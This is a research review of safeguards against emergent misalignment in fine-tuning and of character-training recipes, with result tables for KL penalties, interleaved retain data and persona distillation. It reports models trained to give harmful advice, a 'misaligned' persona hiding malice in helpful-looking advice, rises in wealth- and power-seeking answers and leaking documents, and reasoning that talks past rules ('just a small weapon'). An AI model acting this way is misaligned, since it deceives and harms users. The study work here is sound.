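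Choosing the examples takes little compute. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with three misaligned models and one aligned model takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs. Training the three misaligned models would take another 2.4 GPU-hours at the same rates, bringing the total to about 4% of the compute for those runs. The same estimate assumes that fine-tuning on an example takes nine times as much compute as one forward pass on it. The KL penalty needs one extra forward pass per example through the original model, so it adds about 11% to the compute for every run.

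### Results for the 7B model

The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge classed as misaligned or incoherent. Selected interleaving is the version without refusals.

| Dataset | Safeguard | General, misaligned | General, incoherent | In-domain, misaligned | In-domain, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | 4.0 | 19.0 | 51.6 | 10.6 |
| | KL, λ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
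| | Interleaving, 5% | 0.6 | 14.6 | 51.7 | 9.6 |
| | Selected, 5% | 0.3 | 13.1 | 52.8 | 8.8 |
| Legal | None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 31.9 |
| | KL, λ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| | Interleaving, 5% | 2.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 35.0 |
| | Selected, 5% | 0.8 | 15.0 | 21.7 | 33.9 |
| Medical | None | 19.8 | 11.2 | 51.7 | 32.1 |
| | KL, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 35.8 | 3.5 |
| | Interleaving, 5% | 4.4 | 13.3 | 52.0 | 31.0 |
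| | Selected, 5% | 1.5 | 10.6 | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Security | None | 26.3 | 19.4 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| | KL, λ = 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| | Interleaving, 5% | 1.4 | 26.1 | 17.2 | 45.6 |
| | Selected, 5% | 1.3 | 14.9 | 18.2 | 44.5 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by 90–92% on every dataset, but it kept only 38% of the uptake on legal advice, 39% on security, 50% on code and 69% on medicine. Plain interleaving cut general misalignment by 87% on average and selected interleaving by 94.3%, and both kept at least 93% of the uptake on every dataset. With selected interleaving, in-domain misalignment was slightly higher than with no safeguard on three of the four datasets, though differences this small could easily be noise.

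The penalty probably removed more of the trait than these percentages suggest. The judge classed 44% of the answers to security questions as incoherent when the model was trained without a safeguard, and 3% when it was trained with the penalty. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on correct answers to security questions, only 0.2% of its answers were incoherent. The incoherence therefore comes with the harmful advice, and the judge may be misclassifying some bad advice as incoherent. If so, the model lost the trait in many of the answers that the penalty made coherent. Counting only coherent answers, the penalty kept 23% of the uptake on security and 49% on medicine. Such misclassification may also explain why the model trained on security advice looks more misaligned on general questions (26%) than on security questions (17%).

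On general questions, by contrast, the KL penalty's much lower rate of incoherent answers is a real advantage. Selected interleaving left the rate between 11% and 15%, and a customer would notice if their model answered one everyday question in seven incoherently.

These results look much better for mixing than those of Azarbal and colleagues, whose roughly 300 retain examples left Qwen3-8B slightly less aligned on general questions. When Kaczér and colleagues added 270 examples to bad medical advice, general misalignment fell by 78%. The retain sets and models differ, but part of the contrast may come from the two teams' thresholds for misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues counted every answer scoring below 80 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30. If mediocre retain data raise an answer's score from 20 to 60, it no longer counts as misaligned under the 30-point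 threshold but still does under the 80-point one.

The amount of retain data also explains little of the difference between experiments. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on as many ordinary chat examples as bad medical ones, and 28.5% of its coherent answers to general questions were still misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues used half as many WildGuardMix examples as harmful ones, and only 0.5% of their 7B model's answers and 1.3% of their 32B model's were misaligned. Both experiments used the 30-point rule, but their medical data and test questions differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, the gap is wide enough that the content of the retain data is a likely cause. Harmless requests from a safety dataset may be more useful than everyday conversation. Running both retain sets on the same harmful data would test this.

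### Two other safeguards

Kaczér and colleagues also tested LDIFS, a penalty on the squared distance between the two models' internal activations, measured at every fifth layer. It had almost no effect on spillover or uptake at any weight from 0.01 to 1. They conclude that the method doesn't mitigate emergent misalignment, but the penalty was probably too small to matter even at the highest weight, since a hundredfold increase changed almost nothing. A fair test would increase the weight until uptake began to fall.

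Preventative steering adds a vector associated with an "evil" persona to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Since the vector already pushes the model towards harmful answers, the weights need to change less, and less harm should remain once the vector is removed. This worked very well for medical advice, where a strength of 1.5 cut general misalignment from 19.8% to 1.5% and uptake only from 51.7% to 49.5%, with hardly any incoherence. On legal advice, it did no better than the KL penalty. Reducing general misalignment to 3.4% also reduced uptake from 22.7% to 8.9%. Steering also requires a vector for the unwanted persona, so the provider has to know which persona to guard against, much as it needs examples of misaligned models to compute the perplexity gap.

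### A stronger penalty costs uptake, and more retain data doesn't

Kaczér and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and then to in-domain questions:

| λ | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 16.7 |
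| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 13.8 / 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 2.7 |

For code, a weight of 0.03 is better than the 0.1 that Kaczér and colleagues chose for their main comparison. It cuts general misalignment by 87% and keeps 97% of the uptake, so it nearly matches interleaving. No tested weight does as well on the advice datasets. At 0.03 the model still gives misaligned answers to 10–18% of general questions, and at 0.1 it has lost much of the trait. Kaczér and colleagues tested no weights between these two, and 0.05 might do somewhat better than either. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 isn't worthwhile on any dataset, since it removes between 47% and 93% of the remaining uptake and reduces spillover by at most three points.

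General misalignment falls proportionally faster than uptake as the penalty grows. At a penalty of 0.1 on medical advice, 8% of the general misalignment remains, compared with 69% of the uptake. A low rate can fall by a larger factor than a high one even when the trait weakens everywhere, so these figures alone don't show that the penalty makes the trait narrower. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares such rates on a probit scale, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100.

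The penalty also made the models more coherent at weights too low to reduce uptake. On code, a weight of 0.01 reduced incoherent answers to general questions from 19.0% to 1.4%, and on medical advice from 11.2% to 4.3%. A provider could therefore try combining a weak penalty with interleaved data, using the data to prevent most of the misalignment and the penalty to keep the answers coherent.

Adding more interleaved data had a very different effect from strengthening the penalty. With plain WildGuardMix data at 50%, the 7B model kept 95% to 101% of the uptake it had without a safeguard. The lowest figure at any amount was 86%, on legal advice at 20%. Retained answers about holiday plans don't contradict harmful advice about medicine, so a model can learn both. The next table gives the average percentage reduction in general misalignment across the four datasets, calculated from the published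 rates. The baseline rates for the 32B model come from an earlier version of the paper, so its half of the table is a little less certain.

| Retain data | 7B: 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 32B: 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 87 | 92 | 97 | 40 | 82 | 92 | 95 |
| Selected, refusals kept | 50 | 88 | 97 | 98 | 37 | 70 | 95 | 98 |
| Selected, refusals removed | 56 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 39 | 87 | 96 | 98 |
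| Original model's answers | 44 | 85 | 88 | 96 | 57 | 86 | 97 | 99 |

Interleaving at 1%, or 54 examples, is too weak to rely on. Most of the benefit appears by 5%, and by 50% it hardly matters how the provider chose the examples, so selecting them carefully mainly lets the provider use less data.

More plain data made the 7B model less coherent. After legal training, the rate of incoherent answers to general questions rose from 20% to 33% when the share of interleaved data increased from 5% to 20%. With selected data, the rate stayed at about 15% or below. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the safe examples may sometimes conflict with the customer's subject.

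### Selection helped less in the larger model

Without a safeguard, the 32B model became more misaligned than the 7B model. After training on legal or security advice, it gave misaligned answers to 41% of general questions. The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by 93% on average, slightly more than in the 7B model, but it also reduced uptake even more than it had there. The 32B model kept 59% of the uptake on medical advice, 41% on code and only about a quarter on legal and security advice.

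On the larger model, interleaving 5% selected data was less effective than the penalty and reduced misalignment by 87% on average. It was weakest on medical advice, where 7.9% of answers to general questions were still misaligned, compared with 2.5% under the penalty. With 20% selected data, the average reduction rose to 96%, and the model still kept between 83% and 97% of its uptake. The 5% that works for a 7B model may therefore be too little for a larger one, but two model sizes are too few to show whether the necessary amount keeps growing with size.

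Filtering out refusals also mattered much more. At 5% with refusals kept, selecting examples by perplexity gap gave a smaller reduction (70%) than choosing them at random (82%). After security training, 14.4% of answers to general questions were misaligned when the retain set included refusals, compared with 5.7% when it didn't. A large perplexity gap identifies answers that a misaligned model wouldn't give, but some of these answers teach the model nothing about most of the questions it will face.

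Answers from the original 32B model protected about as well as the selected data, and they left the model far more coherent. With 20% of this data, fewer than 1% of its answers to general questions were incoherent on any dataset, compared with about 7% for plain WildGuardMix. For the 7B model the same change also helped, but incoherence at 20% remained between 12% and 17%. (The summary table in the ICML paper seems to credit the 7B model with these answers' results at 5%, but the numbers match those for 20%.)

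### Redefined arithmetic, Faroese and school mathematics

Many of a provider's customers have harmless data, and they will also go elsewhere if a safeguard prevents their models from learning. Kaczér and colleagues used three benign tasks to test whether models could still learn.

For OpSwap, they invented an arithmetic task that changes what the operators mean. On tier 0 the symbols have their usual meanings. On tier 1 the plus sign means multiplication and the multiplication sign means addition, so "4 + 2" equals 8. Tier 2 also exchanges subtraction and division, and tier 3 gives all four symbols new meanings in a cycle. The model has to simplify an expression step by step, and only an exact match with the right answer counts. They generated 10,000 problems for each tier and trained on 9,000 of them. The scores, in per cent, were:

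| Training | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| No safeguard | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Interleaving, 5% | 36.2 | 29.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing on any tier with changed operators. It did better than the other models on ordinary arithmetic, which didn't conflict with what it had already learned. The 5% interleaved data made almost no difference to learning on any tier.

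A score of exactly zero is surprising for a penalty weight of 0.1. At a step where the training data always give the new answer and the original model almost never does, the best compromise depends on the type of KL. With an averaged forward KL, a model that can set each probability freely should give the new answer with probability $1/(1+0.1)\approx 0.91$. If five such steps decide a problem, the model should get all of them right 62% of the time, and the score on tier 1 should fall from 30% to perhaps 19%. With a reverse KL, and an original model that gives the new answer once in a million times, the best probability per step is about 0.69, and the expected score is between 4% and 5%.

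The penalty in these runs was therefore probably stronger than its nominal weight of 0.1. If the code sums the divergence over an answer of 50 tokens but averages the ordinary loss, the effective weight is 5. The best forward-KL compromise then gives the new answer only 17% of the time at each step, and a chain of five steps almost never succeeds. Alternatively, training may have stopped before the model reached the compromise. Either way, the result is good evidence that a penalty on the training text can block a harmless task, but other developers can't infer from it which weight will do so in their own code.

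The second task, FoQA, consists of reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Kaczér and colleagues chose it as a realistic task that should require a lot of new knowledge. The original model scored 0%. Fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6% without a safeguard, 44.55% with the KL penalty, and 43.85% with 5% interleaved data. They caution that the improvements might not be significant. When they later repeated the training without a safeguard using five random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. The penalty's gain of about three points is large compared with this variation, so the penalty is very unlikely to have really harmed performance on the task.

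The penalty may have interfered little with learning the Faroese task because the task is closer to what Qwen already did than its original score of 0% suggests. Each answer must exactly match a passage in the accompanying text, so a model that finds the right passage but wraps it in a sentence scores zero. If the original Qwen often did this, fine-tuning mostly had to teach it to copy the passage and stop, which requires few words that were improbable under the original model. On OpSwap, the original model assigns a high probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, and every correct answer contradicts what it would predict. The gain in a task's score is therefore a poor guide to how much a KL penalty will interfere. Before training, a provider could instead measure how improbable the customer's answers are under the original model.

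The third task was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen on it with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the coding experiment. The KL penalty lowered the score by about three points. Qwen could already solve many such problems, so the task required less change from its earlier behaviour than OpSwap did.

Persona fine-tuning could resemble either OpSwap or Faroese. Teaching the museum's chatbot to add a joke to an otherwise normal answer is a modest change, because the original model already gives jokes some probability. If the museum wants a dinosaur who believes it is living 66 million years ago, the chatbot has to contradict the original model's answers about the date, the city and itself. A penalty on the training text would then work against the most distinctive parts of the character.

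### Later training can undo the protection

A customer may fine-tune the same model again without the safeguard. Kaczér and colleagues describe earlier work in which Turner, Soligo and colleagues also used a KL penalty to train models that gave harmful advice on one subject but stayed aligned on others. These narrow models fitted the training data less well than generally misaligned ones did. After a little further training without the penalty, they readily became misaligned on other subjects too.

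This fits the idea that general misalignment is the easier solution. The penalty keeps the model away from it, and once the penalty is removed, the remaining training loss pushes the model back. A provider then has to include the penalty in every later round of training on the same kind of data. A useful test would be whether models trained with interleaved data relapse as easily. They reach the same uptake as unprotected models, so the harmful examples should push them less strongly towards a new solution, but the retained answers also stop constraining the models once they are dropped from training.

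Interleaving may also leave misalignment that the 24 general questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of chat requests and up to 90% insecure code, and these models looked aligned until a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Further training on benign data did not reliably remove misalignment either. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models first trained only on insecure code could still be misaligned on prompts with hints of code after up to 10,000 benign examples.

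Kaczér and colleagues' 5% mixes contain an even larger share of harmful examples, so their models might give dangerous answers to a question about a pharmacist's career, for example, which resembles a request for medical advice but isn't one. A KL penalty on the training text could do better on such questions because it restrains the model most on text like the training data, which is also why it reduces uptake. Comparing the two safeguards on questions just outside the training subject would show how much of interleaving's advantage remains.

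## Character training: what recipes for a whole persona hold fixed

If a company wants its assistant to have the same character in every conversation, the trait can't be confined to one subject or system prompt. Suppose the museum decides that its chatbot should be warm and playful with everyone, including people who write about refunds. A gentle joke in a refund letter now counts as uptake. The chatbot should still get the refund amount right and refuse to tell a child how to climb into the penguin enclosure. An anchor that held the old answers fixed would preserve the correct amount, but also the old manner.

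Developers call this kind of persona fine-tuning character training. Anthropic and OpenAI both use it but have not disclosed their full methods. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open implementation, and two studies from 2026 use other recipes. In all three, the developer writes a constitution (here, a list of statements or rules describing the character) and trains the model to follow it without having the text in its context. The recipes differ in what they do to preserve the model's other behaviour.

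### Open Character Training and DPO

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas into each of three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Some personas concern style, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Others concern values. The "flourishing" persona puts the good of humanity first, "loving" cares for all living beings, and "misaligned" hides malice in advice that looks helpful. Each persona has a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics, so a joke in a refund letter would be close to following it.

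The first stage of training uses two answers to each prompt. The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, answers in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, the model being trained, answers the same prompt without those instructions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the student to make the teacher's answer more likely relative to its own.

DPO starts from the best policy under an ordinary reverse KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ for a reward $r$ and a penalty weight $\beta$. Solving for the reward gives

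$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Every policy therefore implies a reward, and nobody has to train a separate reward model. DPO assumes that the chosen answer $y^+$ beats the rejected answer $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r^+-r^-)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel, which leaves the loss

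$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The margin $m$ is how far, in nats, training has moved the log-odds between the two answers from where the original model had them.

Maiya and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. At this value, the implied probability that the teacher's answer wins reaches 90% when the margin $m$ is about 22 nats, or 0.07 nats per token over 300 tokens. At $\beta=1$, a margin of 2.2 nats would be enough. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the original before the gradient shrinks.

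This keeps the model near the original less strongly than its origin in a KL penalty suggests. The teacher's answer is preferred in every pair in these data, so the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows and has no minimum at any finite distance from the original model. $\beta$ affects how quickly the pull toward the teacher's answers weakens as $m$ grows, but how far the model ends up also depends on the length of training and the other loss terms.

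$\beta$ also constrains only the odds between the two answers. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer falls from −200 to −210 and that of the rejected answer from −150 to −190. The margin is then 30 nats and the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.05, but the model has become less likely to give either answer. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be worse than both.

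Two further loss terms limit this. One is the supervised loss on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.1, which rises when those answers become less likely. The other is a per-token KL penalty, which Maiya and colleagues added "for stability". Their description of the training omits the penalty's weight and direction. If it compares the two models on the training answers, it is the kind of penalty that greatly reduced uptake in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. Maiya and colleagues' trained models still showed their personas clearly, so the penalty can't have been strong enough to block them.

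### General prompts that teach the persona

Some of the prompts come from LIMA, a public set of general instructions. The rest relate to the constitution. The researchers wrote several by hand for each of its statements, and another language model produced many more from these examples.

The LIMA prompts cover ordinary requests unrelated to the persona, and in this recipe they help the persona spread to such requests. The teacher answers them in character, and the original model's own answers serve as the rejected ones. Self-generated replay would instead use those answers as retain data. Training on the LIMA prompts can protect competence here only to the extent that the teacher's answers are correct as well as in character.

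In the second stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the model writes about itself. It answers ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. Two copies of the model also hold 2,000 conversations of ten turns each. The model writes all of this with the constitution in its system prompt. The researchers then remove the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the text for one epoch with the ordinary supervised loss. They describe no KL term for this stage.

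As in replay, the loss pulls the model towards whichever model wrote the text. Here that is the already trained model with the constitution in its prompt, so the loss reinforces the new character and does nothing directly to keep the model near the original.

Adding introspection after DPO made the character more persistent. In one test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model then replied to "Tell me more." A classifier tried to identify the persona from that reply. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

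### Benchmarks by persona

Maiya and colleagues report five standard benchmarks for three of the 11 personas. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, WinoGrande tests what pronouns refer to, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. ARC Challenge covers school science, and MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects. The changes from the original model, in percentage points, were:

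| Model | Persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| | Loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| | Misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen | Flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| | Loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| | Misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
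| Gemma | Flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| | Loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| | Misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

They conclude that only the misaligned persona notably reduced capability, but Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA with both well-meaning personas. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the loss is unlikely to be noise. The content of the personas doesn't explain it well either, because the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell people hard truths, lost almost as much as the loving one, which might go along with a comforting misconception. Qwen also gained 8 to 11 points on WinoGrande with all three personas, including the misaligned one, so the gain probably comes from something the three training runs had in common. Averaging the five benchmarks would hide both changes.

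The misaligned persona shows how much knowledge retention depends on the teacher's answers. Under its constitution, this persona gives plausible but misleading advice, so the teacher answered many LIMA questions subtly wrongly. After training on those answers, Llama lost 17 points on ARC and 13.5 on MMLU. The training recipe, including its KL term, was the same as for the other personas, but it did not protect the knowledge these benchmarks test once the chosen answers contained errors. The other two personas may have kept most of that knowledge simply because the teacher answered correctly.

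Maiya and colleagues compare their full method with system prompts, activation steering and DPO alone. None of these comparisons removes the KL term or the LIMA prompts, so they don't show whether either one explains why benchmark performance was preserved. The researchers suggest that LoRA may have kept the changes small, but leave open other causes. A proper test of the KL term would train the same persona with and without it, stop both runs at the same level of persona uptake, and compare benchmark scores.

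The evidence on safety is weaker. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama responds only that it can't help, and several of the trained personas also decline, each in its own manner. But this is a single example, and none of the five benchmarks measures refusals.

### Three models with one character

The recipe preserved very little of the original character. To measure character, Maiya and colleagues gave each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. They used 25,000 such answers to calculate an Elo rating, as in chess, for each of about 150 traits.

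Before training, the models' trait rankings were quite different. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between models rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

A strong KL penalty would have kept each model's character close to that of its original, and so kept the three apart. Their convergence suggests that no term in the loss had this effect, at least for the traits in the list. That suits a developer who wants the new persona everywhere, but any quirk of the old assistant worth keeping would have to be written into the constitution. However, GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, and the researchers acknowledge that using models to evaluate models may introduce bias and circularity.

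### Distilling from the same model under a prompt

The teacher can also be the original model. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used this approach to make models cautious with their own resources. The rationale is that a misaligned agent that dislikes risk might accept a modest payment to cooperate with people, whereas a risk-neutral one would gamble on rebelling.

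The constitution specifies how cautious the agent should be. The agent values a change of $x$ dollars in its wealth at $u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$, so a 50% chance of \$100 is worth about \$38 to it. It should therefore prefer a sure \$40 to that gamble, but it should turn down a sure \$5 for a 75% chance of \$600, because refusing every gamble would also be a failure.

Write $c$ for the constitution. The model in training answers a prompt without seeing $c$, and the loss compares its next-token probabilities with those of the original model when $c$ is in the system prompt:

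$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

This is the reverse KL penalty from reinforcement learning, except that the reference model is given the constitution $c$. The objective has no reward and no other loss term. Without $c$, the two models would start out identical, so the model being trained would have nothing to learn.

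Dhoot and colleagues estimate the divergence from the tokens the model samples. Suppose the model is choosing whether to recommend a gamble or a safe choice, and it picks the gamble with probability 0.6 while the prompted copy picks it with probability 0.1. If the model samples the gamble, the log-ratio is $\ln(0.6/0.1)\approx 1.79$, and training makes that choice less likely. If it samples the safe choice, the log-ratio is $\ln(0.4/0.9)\approx -0.81$, and training makes that choice more likely. Where the constitution makes no difference to the next token, the log-ratio starts at zero, and training opposes any drift.

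The same term therefore teaches the trait and preserves the model's other behavior, as long as the prompts are in the training set, so the developer doesn't have to separate the two. If the museum's original chatbot still calculates refunds correctly when a system prompt makes it playful, distillation trains the new chatbot to be playful and calculate refunds correctly. But distillation also teaches any flaw in how the original follows its prompt, such as making a cruel joke to a bereaved visitor.

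Dhoot and colleagues used 960 training prompts about decisions under uncertainty, in 16 areas from personal finance to farming. In one prompt, a laboratory has to decide whether to risk its only PCR machine on an ambitious project. They left out menus of gambles with numerical probabilities because the main test uses that format. The set contains no general retain prompts, so the loss doesn't directly preserve how the model writes refund letters and poems or answers dangerous requests.

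### Small divergence, incomplete trait

The researchers tried 12 versions of the risk-averse constitution on four models. They measured uptake by how often the model picked the gamble that an agent with the target utility would pick. With the best version for each model, the rates in per cent were:

| Model | Original | Original with constitution | After distillation | Final KL, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
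| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 84.6 | 53.7 | 0.034 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 | 85.8 | 39.3 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 0.021 |

Qwen3.8-27B was the model closest to its prompted copy on the training prompts, but it was 46 points away from it on the test. An average over tokens can hide a large difference in a few decisions, as with the rare goblins. The test questions also had a different format. A developer who monitors only the KL during training could wrongly conclude that the model had learned the whole character.

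Gemma-4-31B had the opposite problem. On 64 further questions where taking the gamble was correct, the original model and the prompted copy were always right, while the distilled model was always wrong. When it had to divide a budget between a gamble and a safe option, it put everything into the safe option, typically in a two-token answer. It had learned to be cautious but not to calculate when a gamble was worth taking. The training prompts weren't enough to transfer the prompted copy's correct behaviour to these questions.

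The comparison also includes DPO with the same $\beta$ of 0.1 that Maiya and colleagues used. Training with DPO on 600 pairs of answers hardly changed the main test scores of three of the four models. The two experiments differ in their data and extra loss terms, but the same $\beta$ can evidently accompany a large change of character or almost none.

### Side effects of an unrelated persona

Outside the target, Dhoot and colleagues found one consistent change. The models more often preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later, which the tests call myopic reward. To check whether the risk content was responsible, they also trained each model on an unrelated persona, the meticulous and welcoming keeper of a small-town mineral collection. The table gives the percentage of answers showing each behaviour, with the risk-averse figures averaged over the 12 constitutions:

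| Model | Myopic: original | Risk-averse | Mineral keeper | Wealth-seeking: original | Risk-averse | Mineral keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4 | 68.3 | 62.8 | 71.7 | 70.2 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 24.6 | 43.3 | 28.2 | 71.2 | 73.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.9 | 71.7 | 52.7 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.1 | 25.6 | 5.9 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 93.0 |

In the two Gemma models, the risk-averse constitutions seem to cause most of the increase in myopic answers. In the Qwen models, the mineral keeper produced about half of the increase. Training on risk-neutral and risk-seeking constitutions did not have this effect on the larger Qwen, so distillation alone does not explain the increase either.

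The mineral keeper's constitution mentions neither money nor risk, yet wealth-seeking answers rose by 12 to 23 points on all four models, and power-seeking answers rose by 5 to 13 points. Each figure comes from one training run, but all four models moved the same way, which is unlikely to be chance. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers might not predict how the models would act. Still, training in a persona with a harmless constitution, such as a museum's kindly curator, may have harmful side effects.

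General knowledge changed little. The average score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, stayed within 1.5 points of the original for every model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma-4-12B rose from 28% to an average of 44%, and about as much with the three control constitutions. Training on questions about risk is unlikely to have taught it that much science. The scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong, so the model may just have become better at giving the single letter the test requires.

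The KL term is the entire loss in this recipe, so the model can't be trained without it. Dhoot and colleagues varied the constitution and the amount of training, but they describe no version with added retain prompts. The stable MMLU-Redux scores therefore don't show how much the loss helped keep them stable. A developer could easily add retain prompts, such as refund letters and science questions, to the training set. For some of these, the developer could also leave the constitution out of the reference model's prompt, which would make the loss on those prompts an ordinary penalty for changing the original behaviour.

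### Mathematics, code and chat beside the constitution

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, put general tasks directly into the character training of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Their constitutions share five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid harm, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses to six others. The last two are easy to measure because the original model shows neither preference. Three versions of the constitution give different reasons for the rules, but the choice of reasons made little difference to the results.

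Training had three stages. The model first trained on about 25 million tokens of synthetic documents describing its character. It then trained on 5,104 questions with answers: 2,052 about the constitution, 2,052 in mathematics and 1,000 in coding. The original model wrote all the answers with the constitution in its context, and the researchers kept mathematics and coding answers only if they were correct. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which each step combined 16 constitution questions, 16 mathematics problems, 16 coding problems and 8 chat requests. For two of the constitutions, each step also included two questions about the model's reasons for its behaviour.

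Training on the mathematics and code problems can improve the model's mathematics as well as hold its behaviour fixed, because the last stage rewards only correct solutions. To earn the reward, the answer must also help the user and break no rule. The published settings for these stages list no KL coefficient.

Scores on GPQA and on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell after training on the synthetic documents but had nearly recovered by the end of the last stage. According to the listed settings, the stage that lowered the scores used only synthetic documents, and both later stages included mathematics and code, which could explain the recovery. But the later stages also trained the model to answer questions again, and that might have been enough. The main results don't include character training without the mathematics, code and chat, so they can't separate these explanations.

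Character training had mixed effects on safety, which did not simply follow capability. The original model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of dangerous requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while every character-trained model did so for at most 1.4%. In simulated office tasks, where a model can do things like leak confidential documents, harmful actions rose from 2.4% to 9.6% with one constitution and to 6.5% with another. With the third, the rate was 3.7%, too close to the original to count as a clear change. Testing only science questions and refusals would not have revealed the increase in harmful actions.

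### When later training rewards misbehaviour

Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward behaviour that the constitution forbids. In one experiment, they rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests written as mathematics problems. Training also included the plain versions of these requests, and answering those lowered the model's reward.

After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of held-out mathematical versions, compared with 60% for the character-trained models. By 120 steps the rates were about the same. The early difference can't be due to the rule against harm, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule was slowed about as much. The plain requests worked as retain data for the original model, which still gave almost no harmful answers to them. This fits the earlier experiments, in which the examples that best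 limited the trained behaviour were close to it but called for a different response.

In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". For the original model, the figure was 34%. Character training hadn't simply removed the rules, so a test that only asked a model to state them might miss the change in its behavior.

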